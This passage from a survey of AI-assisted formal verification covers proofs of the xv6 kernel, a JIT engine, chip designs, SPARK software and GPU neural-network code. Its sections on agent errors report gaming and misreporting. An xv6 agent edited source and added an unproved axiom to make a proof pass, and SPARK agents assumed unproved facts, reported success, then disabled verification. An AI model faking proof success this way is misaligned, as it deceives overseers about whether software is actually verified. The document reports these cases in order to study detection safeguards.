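The largest of these projects is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6, carried out with Claude Code and described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). xv6 is a small Unix-like teaching operating system that Kaashoek helped write. Unlike seL4, it has a file system and drivers inside the kernel, runs on several cores at once, and allows interrupts while the kernel is working. It was not designed to be easy to verify. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

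The main theorem describes what the computer can print on its console, given what a user types. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and of the initial disk, which holds the shell and six other verified programs:

| What the user does | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| Types `echo hello world` | The only possible response is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as the shell failing to start `echo` for lack of memory |
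| Writes "again" to a file, reboots, and searches the file for the letter a | The search prints "again", or a listed error |
| Runs an unknown program in a sandbox | Anything may appear until the next reboot, but the program can't damage the kernel, or change any file it wasn't given access to |
| Overwrites the shell's own program file | The kernel's invariants still hold, but the output may be anything |

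A learning agent's code would probably belong in the third row. If nobody has proved anything about the code, the theorem shows that it is confined but doesn't describe what it does.

The theorem is a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich address this by running xv6 in an emulator, where it does print.

### A model of the whole computer

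Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model covers much of the hardware behaviour that seL4's proofs assume or leave out. For each core they use the official RISC-V instruction-set model, written in the Sail language. This model includes the steps within an instruction, such as looking up an address in the page table. They add memory, a disk controller that writes to memory by itself, two serial ports, an interrupt controller, and power failures that can occur between any two steps.

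Cores don't always see each other's writes immediately, so the model keeps a log of all writes and gives each core a position in it. Suppose x was 0 and core 1 has just appended "x = 1" to the log. Core 2, whose position is before this entry, may read either 0 or 1. If core 2 executes an atomic instruction, its position moves to the end of the log and it can only read 1. Instruction fetches have a separate position, because a RISC-V core may keep running old instructions from its cache after new ones have reached memory.

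This exposed a real bug. After loading a new program, xv6 didn't make the core refresh its instruction cache, so the core could have executed leftover instructions from another program.

### Proving one function at a time

With eight cores and several devices acting at once, events can happen in too many orders to check each one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, instead uses concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns some registers and memory that no other part may use.

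Suppose two cores add 1 to a shared counter. Each has to load the counter, add 1 and store the result. If both load 5, both store 6, and one increment is lost. xv6 prevents this with a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. The proof gives the lock an invariant:

```
either  lock = 0  and the lock owns the counter
or      lock = 1  and the lock does not own the counter
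```

To acquire the lock, a core atomically swaps a 1 into it and reads the old value. If the old value was 1, another core holds the lock, so this core tries again. If it was 0, the lock owned the counter before the swap and no longer needs to afterwards, so the proof transfers ownership to the core. The proof of the three instructions then doesn't have to cover anything else in the computer. A second core, an interrupt handler or the disk could interfere only if its proof also owned the counter, which the logic rules out. The core has to return ownership of the counter to release the lock.

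Functions aren't built into a processor, and a processor never finishes running. A function's specification in MachCSL is therefore that the processor can safely run forever from the function's first instruction if it can safely run forever from the return address, with certain registers and memory in a certain condition. The calling function's proof shows that continuing from the return address is safe. Kaashoek and Zeldovich combine all these proofs into a theorem about the raw machine that holds for every order of events. The theorem's statement about the console includes nothing about locks or ownership.

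Working on the binary also removes the compiler from the trusted base, so the proof has to deal with the compiler's stranger optimisations. For example, xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of a process record. GCC avoids the slow division instruction by dividing by 8 with a shift, then multiplying by a constant that acts like 1/45 when numbers wrap round. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap at 256, the constant would be 165. Multiplying 90 by 165 gives 14,850, which wraps to 2, the same as 90/45. This works only for exact multiples of 45, so the proof has to show that the shifted distance is always a multiple of 45.

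For programs without their own proofs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that when arbitrary instructions run without kernel privileges, after every step either the program is still confined to its own memory or the processor has jumped to the kernel's handler. While proving this, they learned that such a program can put its core to sleep with a single instruction. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to change the invariant to allow it.

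### What the agents got wrong

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program `grep`. It found two more in Sail's RISC-V model and in the tool that translates the model into Lean. One kernel bug let a user overflow a counter by creating enough links to one file, and deleting a link would then crash the kernel.

The agent's workarounds for a failed proof nearly hid another bug. xv6 gives every file a number. When a process released a deleted file, the kernel marked the number as free, briefly held no locks, and only then dropped its own reference to the file. In that gap, another process could create a new file with the same number. If it deleted this file too, the old reference stopped the kernel from cleaning up, and the file's entry stayed on the disk until the next reboot. The agent couldn't prove the function that assigns the numbers, and it didn't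 notice that the bug was the reason. In one attempt it changed xv6's source to make the proof work, and in another it added an axiom that asserted the missing fact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the altered source because the agent had no permission to change the official copy. An automatic report of all the axioms behind the main theorem revealed the added axiom.

Automatic checks missed a third problem. An early theorem about crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, so it implied nothing about recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out when they asked the agent to archive the documents for finished work, and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished.

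The agents were also poor at choosing abstractions. Without guidance on the file system, they wrote every specification in terms of bytes on the disk, and the proofs kept growing until the researchers insisted on concepts such as "file" and "directory". Three parts of the project, including the theorem about arbitrary programs, needed three attempts. Each time, the researchers stopped the agent, threw away its work and restarted it with a more precise goal. For a new kind of system, people may have to provide a lot of this guidance before agents can do the remaining work cheaply.

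### The size of the proof and of what it assumes

Kaashoek and Zeldovich extracted these figures from their logs, which lack about 9% of the agents' sessions:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including building MachCSL | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the two researchers | 6,058, with 160,091 words in total |
| Agents' running time | 2,153 hours, with up to eight sessions at once |
| Rocq code | 1,597,440 lines, of which tools generated 331,166 |
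| AI subscriptions | Less than $3,000, plus rented computers |

About 725,000 of these lines are about the kernel itself, or 109 for each line of its source, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof deals with machine instructions and partly because agents have little reason to be brief.

To understand the theorem, a reader can skip nearly all of this. The statement about the console depends on 630 definitions in 4,627 lines, which describe memory, the devices, the initial disk and the permitted output. It also depends on about 21,000 lines of Sail's processor model and the kernel's bytes. The trusted base includes Rocq's proof checker, the translator from Sail to Rocq, and a script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq.

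Monniaux and Boulmé's review of CompCert suggested testing such models early. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested theirs by running 77 short programs on an emulator, a circuit simulation and, where its devices allowed, a real RISC-V board, and checking whether the model could produce the same results. They found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulator's could reorder them. They corrected the model and then had to repair the disk driver's proof.

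The theorem doesn't apply to every RISC-V chip, because the RISC-V standard lets processors reorder memory operations more freely than the model does. The system also lacks a liveness theorem, which would show that a program eventually gets to run or that an answer eventually appears. It has no confidentiality theorem like seL4's, so secrets might leak from one process to another. The processor model has its floating-point and vector instructions switched off. Ordinary neural-network code uses both heavily, so running it on this system would require a larger processor model and more proofs about the kernel.

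### Code that doesn't exist yet

xv6's own instructions are fixed before the proof begins. Some programs write new machine code while they run, and an agent that improves its own software might do the same. Web browsers have a familiar example, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates the busiest parts of a JavaScript program into machine code on the fly.

Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, proved in Lean that a small JavaScript engine with such a compiler never crashes. He proved this separately for a RISC-V and an x86 binary, for every JavaScript program, command line and set of files. "Never crashes" means that the engine never does any of the following:

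- execute an illegal instruction or cause another processor exception
- touch memory that it hasn't been given, or use memory in a way its permissions forbid
- run generated code before making it executable or, on RISC-V, before refreshing the instruction cache
- make a malformed request to Linux

An engine can satisfy the theorem and still give wrong answers, loop forever, or overwrite the wrong object in memory it is allowed to write to. The proof's internal invariants exclude most such overwrites, but those invariants aren't part of the theorem's statement.

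The JIT compiler speeds up code by assuming that values will keep the types they have had so far. If an addition has only been run on integers, the compiler generates a fast integer addition, preceded by a check that both inputs are integers. If the check fails, the engine returns to its slower interpreter. To save more time, the compiler leaves out checks judged redundant. In a browser, leaving out a check that was needed can let an attacker pass off a number as a memory address.

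Ebner's proof handles the generated code in two steps. The first theorem is that a copy of the JIT compiler, written as a Lean function, produces only code that is safe to run, for every program and every set of guesses. The second is that the compiler inside the binary writes exactly the same instructions as the Lean function. The engine writes new code to fresh memory, makes that memory executable and read-only, and never changes it again, so anything Ebner proves about the code stays true.

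The proof only has to show that the compiler's wrong guesses do no harm. If the compiler mistakes a value for an integer, the program computes a meaningless but valid integer, but if it mistakes a value for an array, the program will treat arbitrary bits as the array's address and length. The invariants therefore track which values are arrays but not which are integers.

### Why the arithmetic can be left open

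SafeJIT stores every value in 64 bits and uses the first 16 to record its type. If those 16 bits are below FFF9 in hexadecimal, the value is a floating-point number. If they are FFFC, it is a pointer to an object. A calculation that produced bits starting with FFFC would create a false pointer. To prevent this, the engine treats each floating-point result as an integer, compares it with the FFF9 limit, and replaces any result at or above that limit with a standard "not a number" value.

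With this check in place, the proof can treat floating-point addition as an operation that returns any 64 bits. The engine also checks the bounds of every array index, including those that come from floating-point calculations. Ebner therefore didn't need to define floating-point arithmetic, and an error in the processor model's floating-point arithmetic can't invalidate the theorem. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that floating-point results are correct, and it would still hold for an engine that computed 0.1 + 0.2 as 7.

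Inference code could be proved safe in the same way. For the factory cart, one could prove that the code that processes camera images never accesses memory outside its own, whatever parameters the learning update has produced. The proof would not need to define any floating-point operations. It would provide the safety condition that CompCert's theorem needs, but the estimated positions of obstacles could still be completely wrong.

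### When code and model share a mistake

The proof initially missed both bugs that Ebner reports from the verification stage. The engine requested an instruction cache refresh from Linux but never checked whether it had succeeded. It also assumed that memory addresses fit into 48 bits, which isn't true of every Linux system. Agents had written both the engine and the model of Linux, and the model contained the same optimistic assumptions. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both within minutes. After he corrected the Linux model, the existing proofs failed at the places where the code needed to change.

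The work took four weeks and produced 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C. Ebner typed about 180 prompts, of which 68 were some version of "please continue". The most important prompt came on the fifth day, when he noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, and the agent had to convert 28,000 lines of proof to it. He started with an advantage, because he could reuse Kaashoek and Zeldovich's approach, their configuration of the RISC-V model and some of their code.

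### From application to chip

In both of these projects the chain ends at a model of the processor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a stack that continues into hardware. Over five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed five long-running agents that built a compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor. He submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs together.

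Different tools check different parts of this stack. Lean checks the proofs about the compiler and about the hardware descriptions that Lean itself generates. Circuit comparisons, mostly done with a SAT solver, cover the steps from those descriptions to the Verilog code that chip-making tools read, and from the Verilog to the list of connected components. The solver looks for differences between two circuits, much as seL4's tools compare a C function with its binary version. Hickey couldn't move this work into Lean because no public tool could import Verilog in general, so no single theorem covers the whole stack.

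The proofs also cover only part of the chip. In the design that Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from descriptions generated in Lean. Agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614, including the processor core. He later submitted a larger revision but hasn't published what share of its flip-flops came from Lean. Silver, the processor beneath CakeML, still has the stronger guarantee because its proof covers the whole core and is combined with the compiler's proof in a single theorem.

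### Correct proofs of incomplete requirements

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much can go wrong above a proof. Philipp directed agents that wrote encryption and networking software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with automatic verification. Like Dafny's verifier, the SPARK tools generate logical conditions, called proof obligations, for SMT solvers. The agents' software passed all 49,280. The proofs are about the source code, but an unverified compiler produces the binary.

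For a few components, including the hash functions and AES encryption, the obligations amount to functional correctness. For most of the rest they show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or an index out of range. Two defects slipped through this gap:

- In SSH, a protocol for secure connections, both sides compute encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. The connection opened normally, because the opening exchange doesn't use these keys, and the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH.
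- An encryption scheme called FrodoKEM packs a number of bits into each coefficient, and the right number depends on the chosen security level. The agent always packed two, which is right only for the lowest level. Official test data for the higher levels revealed the mistake.

Neither bug contradicts a proof, because no specification included the requirement that the bug violated. A cart's inference code could fail in the same way, for example by reading an image's colour channels in the wrong order while every memory access remained valid.

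Philipp's agents also cheated. SPARK lets a programmer state a fact and have the tools assume it, and an agent that couldn't prove some of its obligations assumed them instead and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent switched off verification for many parts of the code. He couldn't ban that too, because it is sometimes legitimate for code that interacts with the operating system, so he had to review such cases himself. The axiom report that exposed the false proof about xv6 is a stronger safeguard because it covers everything that one final theorem depends on. Philipp's collection of separate programs has no such theorem.

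### Comparing the effort with person-years

These projects reported elapsed time, and they proved quite different things:

| Project | Time | What the proofs cover | Main things it reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq pass | 96 hours | One compiler pass, for programs that terminate | A human proof of a similar pass |
| SafeJIT | 4 weeks | Two binaries never crash | Sail models, a separation logic for Lean, parts of the xv6 project |
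| Axon | 34 days | A small compiler, from syntax tree to assembly | Well-known methods for compiler proofs |
| Hickey's stack | 5 weeks | Separate links, and part of a chip | Lean's mathematical library |
| xv6 | 102 days | Console output of a kernel and seven programs, as a safety property | The RISC-V Sail model, a separation logic for Rocq |

xv6 allows the closest comparison with seL4. If both researchers had worked on it full-time, 102 days would come to about 0.56 person-years. seL4's proof down to the binary took 13 person-years, or 22.5 with the specifications and general tools. By this count the older project took between 23 and 40 times as much human work.

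The ratio is only a rough guide, because each proof covers things the other doesn't. xv6 has a file system, several cores and a far more detailed hardware model. seL4's proof describes everything each system call does and shows that every call returns. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its methods, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with mature tools and had been publishing work on verified file systems since 2015. Hickey is also a formal-methods specialist, and Paraskevopoulou had helped write the proof her agent imitated, so none of these projects shows what a team without such experience could do.

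Philipp gives a similar figure, saying that agents reduce the effort of supervision by a factor of 20 to 40. He bases this on one comparison, between six weeks of a junior developer's work and about six hours of his own.

The effort saved on later changes may matter more. A proof about a binary depends on the exact position of every instruction, so even a small edit to the source breaks the proof in many places. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6 26 times during the project, and agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes after two prompts. The slowest repair took 12 hours. Most of these changes were small, so the repair times aren't comparable to the person-year it took to verify the new seL4 feature. Still, few human teams would re-prove a kernel after every recompilation.

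Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had an agent translate the whole development from Rocq to Lean. The Lean version is about half as long and can be checked about five times as fast. Several of the gaps in earlier sections exist only because two theorems are in different proof assistants, such as the gap between the verified planner in Isabelle and CakeML's compiler in HOL4. An agent could probably close that gap with a similar translation.

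## Neural-network inference code: arithmetic, GPU programs and compilers

The chains of proofs in earlier sections end in code for ordinary processors. Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose compilers and drivers have no correctness proofs. In 2026 researchers proved the correctness of several steps between a network's definition and the code a GPU runs. Their proofs use different definitions of arithmetic, so they don't yet combine into one proof.

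### From layers to GPU programs

A neural network is a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W and adds another list b. It then replaces negative results with zero, a step that programmers call ReLU:

```
yᵢ = ReLU( bᵢ + Wᵢ₁·x₁ + Wᵢ₂·x₂ + … + Wᵢₙ·xₙ )
```

If one row of W is (2, −1) and the matching entry of b is 0.5, the inputs (3, 4) give 0.5 + 6 − 4 = 2.5. The inputs (1, 4) give −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Image networks also use convolutions, which apply one small table of weights at every position of an image. Language models use attention, which consists mainly of two matrix products with a softmax between them. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

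Most of the computation is in the long sums. A GPU speeds them up by running thousands of threads at once, in blocks whose threads share a small, fast memory. Programmers write a separate GPU program for each operation, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. (They call these programs kernels, which are unrelated to operating-system kernels.) A library such as PyTorch reads the network's definition, picks a GPU program for each operation, often from NVIDIA's own collection, and launches the programs in order. Compilers such as XLA instead translate the whole definition at once and may merge several operations into one GPU program.

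### Correct code and good behaviour

Calling a network "verified" can mean that its code computes the function its definition specifies, whatever the weights are, or that the function behaves well with these particular weights. If the factory cart's learning update produced a network that couldn't detect people in yellow jackets, the code could still be correct.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools that try to prove that a network f gives an output f(x) satisfying a condition Q for every input x satisfying a condition P. The oldest benchmark is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this depends on the weights, so retraining the network invalidates it.

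A complete system also needs more than a well-behaved network. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides the argument into three lemmas. One establishes a property of the network itself. Another carries that property over from the scaled numbers the network handles to real quantities such as metres. The last shows that the surrounding program is safe whenever it uses a component with that property.

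A proof that the code is correct doesn't have to grow with the number of weights. The core of a matrix product is a loop:

```
sum = 0
for j = 1 to n:
    sum = sum + W[j] * x[j]
```

The proof uses the invariant that after j turns, `sum` equals the total of the first j products. This is true at the start, when both are 0, and each turn adds the next product to both. The argument is the same for three weights or three billion, because W appears in it only as a variable. A large language model repeats the same few kinds of layer dozens of times with different weights, so one theorem about each kind could cover all the copies. The proof work grows with the number of different operations and the complexity of the programs that carry them out.

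### Why the order of a sum matters

The plus sign in that loop stands for floating-point addition, which rounds. As in the CompCert example, the result can then depend on the order of the sum, because double-precision numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart and 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶:

```
(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0
(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1       = 1
```

The order in which a program adds floating-point numbers can change the result. A simple loop that adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order returns 0. A GPU program that gives the first and last numbers to one thread and the middle one to another returns 1. CompCert avoids this problem by keeping the source program's order, but fast GPU code depends on dividing sums among threads, and different libraries divide them in different ways.

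A specification could fix the order of additions and require exactly the same bits, but this would rule out many fast programs. It could instead be written over the real numbers, where the order makes no difference, but then it would not limit rounding error. A program that added 10¹⁶ to every input and subtracted it again would be correct over the reals, yet in double precision it would turn 0.3 into 0. A third option, the closest to what users want, is to specify the real-number result and a limit on the error, but useful limits are hard to prove.

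*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library that represents a network as a graph of operations. The same graph can be interpreted over the reals, over 32-bit floating-point numbers, or over intervals that enclose the possible results, so one can state exactly which arithmetic a theorem is about. George and colleagues also list ordinary ways the verified network can differ from the running one, such as a different convention for padding the edges of an image. TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but the proofs don't cover its GPU programs.

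### Attacks on networks verified over the reals

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a guarantee in practice. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs. They then used MIPVerify, a tool that treats the network as a function on real numbers, to find images whose classification supposedly could not change if every pixel stayed within a small distance of its original value. Their attack has three steps:

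1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just accepts it. For some permitted change to the pixels, the right class now beats a wrong one by a tiny margin.
2. Use MIPVerify to find that worst case.
3. Change its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, staying within the permitted distance, until rounding errors tip the result to the wrong class.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. With Winograd convolution, a fast method that has larger rounding errors, it succeeded on 32 of the 64 images.

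Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger distance than needed does not solve the problem of rounding error, because nothing limits how much a network can magnify an error. They built a network that multiplies a score by 10⁷ before the output, which makes a tiny rounding error as large as a normal score.

Their attack used darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found similar violations for unaltered test images. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, a neuron that computed the sum above could output 0 in the verifier and 1 on the deployed GPU. These networks fooled every verifier in the study. Some of those verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but they bound the result the network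 would give in exact arithmetic, which is not what the GPU computes.

A cart is unlikely to meet one of these images by chance. The attacks matter more if someone else supplies the network, or if people treat the verifier's answer as a theorem about the running code. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with any possible rounding error, rounding the output to the nearest multiple removes the error, and all implementations give the same result.

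### Bit-for-bit proofs of single operations

AI agents now write GPU programs, and an incorrect program can pass a fixed set of tests. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (October 2026) had agents write both the programs and proofs about them. The 30 problems they chose came from KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch operations, and included matrix products, alone or followed by further steps, simple functions such as ReLU, and reductions such as softmax, in which each output depends on many inputs.

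Each program needed proofs of equivalence and thread safety. Equivalence means that for every input, the program returns exactly the 32-bit floating-point numbers that a TorchLean specification defines. Thread safety means that no thread reads or writes outside its arrays and no two threads access the same location in conflicting ways. Lean checks the equivalence proofs, while a separate tool, VerCors, checks thread safety using annotations that the agent adds to the CUDA code.

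The agents had up to five valid attempts at each problem, and both proofs had to succeed in the same attempt. Claude Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Terra:

| Operations | Problems | Equivalent (Opus 5) | Thread-safe (Opus 5) | Both (Opus 5) | Both (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of one number | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix products | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Matrix products with further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
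| Reductions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 11 |

For one of the reductions, Opus 5 found both proofs but never in the same attempt, so only 22 problems count as passed. GPT-5.6 Terra also proved thread safety for 23 problems, though not the same ones, and equivalence for only 18. A program can be safe even when the safety proof is missing. In one matrix product, every access was within bounds, but VerCors couldn't confirm it until the agent stated the array sizes.

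The equivalence proofs caught errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, 0 and −0. Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned 0 for inputs less than zero and returned all other inputs unchanged. Since −0 is not less than zero, it returned −0 where the specification required 0. GPT-5.6 Terra never got softmax right because it used a maximum function that ignores "not a number" values, while the specification passes them on.

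The theorems depend on several assumptions. Lean has no exact definition of the GPU's exponential function, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function. SafeJIT leaves arithmetic unspecified in a similar way, but here the program and the specification must use the same unknown function. The proof holds for any such function, but it applies to a real system only if PyTorch and the GPU program compute exponentials identically. It also assumes that an SMT solver and the translator from CUDA to Lean are correct.

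That translator turns the parallel program into a sequential one, which is justified only if the threads don't interfere. VerCors is supposed to establish this, but it has its own definition of CUDA, and nobody has proved that it agrees with the translator's. The specification also fixes the order of each sum, so a faster matrix product that divided its sums among threads would usually fail the equivalence proof, even if its results were more accurate.

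### GPU programs over exact arithmetic

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) takes the opposite approach, proving GPU programs equivalent to PyTorch operations over exact real numbers. It therefore accepts any order of summation and can handle programs much more like production code. It covers CUDA, AMD's similar language HIP, and PTX, a lower-level language into which NVIDIA's compiler translates CUDA.

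One example multiplies two matrices in PTX. A group of 32 threads copies a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the slabs, and moves on to the next pair. Between these steps the program needs a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait for the others. Without it, a fast thread could overwrite a slab that a slower thread was still reading. Tests may never reveal a missing barrier, because the slower thread may always finish in time on a particular GPU.

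LARK first looks for such races. It divides a program into phases separated by barriers, and requires a Lean proof that no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. The model can then run the threads of each phase one after another, since their order can't affect the result. This last step relies on a well-known theorem that Zhang and colleagues haven't proved in Lean. Next, an AI agent rewrites the long list of instructions as nested loops and proves that the two versions do the same thing. Agents then prove by induction over the loops that the program computes the PyTorch operation.

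LARK itself generates the final theorem from the program's argument list, so an agent can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem, as agents tried to do in the Axon project. But an agent writes the Lean definition of each PyTorch operation, and people have to rely on tests to check that the definition is right.

The open-weight model GLM 5.3 completed the proofs for ten of 12 single operations in PTX, ten in HIP and nine in CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all five proofs in a harder PTX set that included attention. To check that LARK doesn't accept wrong programs, Zhang and colleagues made 42 small changes that altered what a program computes, such as removing a barrier or replacing a plus with a minus. LARK rejected all 42. The number of tokens used for a proof grew roughly in proportion to the program's length and didn't depend on how many blocks of threads the program launched.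 However, each theorem fixes the sizes of the matrices, so a different size needs another proof.

The team also tried ten programs from widely used libraries and proved nine of them. The tenth, a softmax from the llm.c project, contains a real race, in which a thread reads a cell that another thread may be writing. The program then discards the value, so no test of its output could show the problem. Zhang and colleagues changed one line to remove the race, and LARK accepted the new version. All ten programs differed from the code that the libraries ship. Most of the changes affected only the code's form, but one removed the step that unpacks compressed weights, and others treated 64-bit positions as 32-bit ones.

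At the small sizes in the benchmark, the PTX versions of the verified programs were on average 1.46 times as fast as the best vendor library on an NVIDIA H100. LARK can't yet handle some of that GPU's newest instructions, including those that copy data in the background. NVIDIA's library was faster on a batch of matrix products because it used such instructions.

LARK's theorem doesn't cover rounding or overflow. LARK runs a numerical test alongside each proof, which would presumably catch a program that added and subtracted 10¹⁶. The theorem also assumes that the model of the GPU is correct, but Zhang and colleagues tested the definition of each operation against real hardware on random inputs. The tests showed that they had defined an approximate exponential instruction as eˣ when it computes 2ˣ. With that error, any proof about a program that used the instruction would have been valid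 in Lean but wrong about the GPU.

### The gradient of a whole network

A cart that keeps learning also needs the learning update, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ). Most programs compute the gradient ∇L by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network, applying the chain rule at each layer. An error in this code can be hard to notice, since a slightly wrong gradient may still reduce the network's mistakes.

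Koonce's *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* (2026) describes a project that proves the gradients correct over the reals. Koonce represents the backward computation as a graph in Lean. For the simple layer above, one node multiplies by the weights, and another lets the gradient through wherever ReLU's input was positive. A theorem shows that the graph's mathematical meaning equals the true derivative. The theorem about ReLU excludes inputs of exactly zero, where ReLU has no derivative. A small program prints this same graph in StableHLO, a language that machine-learning compilers accept.

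Koonce proved each operation for arbitrary sizes and combined the proofs with the chain rule, so the method extends to large networks. According to the project's page, *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the current version trains networks such as ResNet-34, which reaches 74.14% accuracy on the standard ImageNet photo collection. Six of the seven networks trained on ImageNet come within 0.2 percentage points of the results from ordinary training code, and the seventh, MobileNetV4, does a quarter of a point better.

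StableHLO has no formal definition, so nobody can yet prove that the printed text means the same as the graph. XLA, which translates the text into GPU programs, is also unverified. Koonce tests this translation by running the same network through two independent compilers. On a small network for handwritten digits, the results differed by about 0.0000002 after one step. On another network, they differed by about 0.0001 because the compilers added up long sums in different orders.

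Koonce also proved that rounding changes each output score of a three-layer digit classifier by at most 5,100. In a test, the largest change was 0.000016. The proven limit is too loose to be useful because the proof assumes that every error is as large as possible and that all the errors add up. The limit gets looser with every layer, so a proof like this for a deep network would need another way to bound the errors. One option is to compute a separate bound for each input while the network runs, as Kohlen and colleagues' planner does for its probabilities.

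### Cryptographic proofs of one computation

All the theorems above are about code and hold for every input. Cryptographers have developed a different kind of proof that lets a user check whether an answer from someone else's computer came from the promised model. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, runs the model, and returns the answer with a short proof, which the user can check much faster than they could run the model. A false proof may exist, but finding one should take an impractical amount of computing.

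*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) produced such proofs for complete answers from two language models. It handled 174 tokens (pieces of words) a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. This work is progressing quickly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports early figures from the launch of Attestable, including 53 tokens a second for the much larger Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with checks taking under 0.7 seconds.

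Other methods save time by guaranteeing less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers, and reports one run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds for a full proof of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds, but replaces some of the cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how neural networks behave.

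For the one run it covers, a cryptographic proof is in some ways stronger than a theorem about the code. The user doesn't have to trust the provider's compiler, driver or GPU, because if an error in any of them made the answer wrong, the check would fail. This is similar to translation validation, but it checks every run instead of every compilation. The proof gives no information about the next input, and if the model misclassifies a person as a shadow, it confirms only that the model produced that output. A cart that waited a second for each check would also brake too late, so these proofs suit audits after the event better than control.

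### From network definition to GPU machine code

The next table goes through the links for a network on an NVIDIA GPU:

| Link | What people have proved | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| From the network's file to a graph with a formal meaning | Browne and colleagues proved that 30 imported PyTorch graphs match their specifications | The common exchange formats, ONNX and StableHLO, have no formal definition |
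| From real numbers to floating point | Koonce proved error limits for a small network | The limits are too loose to use |
| From one operation to a GPU program | Zhang and colleagues over the reals, with parallel threads; Browne and colleagues in floating point, for a sequential translation | No theorem covers both rounding and parallel threads |
| From single operations to the whole network | Koonce, for graphs only | PyTorch or XLA chooses the GPU programs, assigns their memory and launches them |
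| From CUDA or PTX to machine code | Nothing | NVIDIA's compilers are trusted |
| From machine code to the GPU | Nothing; LARK's tests cover the combined effect of compiler and hardware | The driver and the hardware are trusted |

Combining LARK's theorems into one about a whole network would require an additional proof that each GPU program leaves all memory outside its output unchanged. The theorem for a layer guarantees that the right output appears in the right place but doesn't rule out writes elsewhere, so a program could satisfy it and still overwrite the next layer's weights. Separation logic is designed for this kind of proof, which looks feasible because LARK already works out where each thread writes.

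Machine code is harder to verify. The seL4 team checked GCC's output against the C code using a detailed model of the Arm instruction set. NVIDIA documents PTX thoroughly, but publishes only a brief list of the instructions that its GPUs actually execute. Without a reliable model of those instructions, one cannot state a theorem about the final binary. Nobody seems to have connected a proof about a neural network to GPU machine code.

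A small network could run without a GPU. If the cart's obstacle detector used integer weights and inputs, its layers would be functions on integers, which CakeML's translator can turn into code with a proof that reaches machine code, or even the Silver processor. Integer sums are exact, so their order wouldn't matter and the proof would need no error limit. The code would be slow, because CakeML performs poorly on programs that use arrays heavily, but all the links in the proof chain exist in one proof assistant. A chain for a network of a few thousand weights therefore looks buildable now, while one for a large language model on a GPU would still stop at the vendor's compiler.

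## What the top-level specification of a learning agent would have to say

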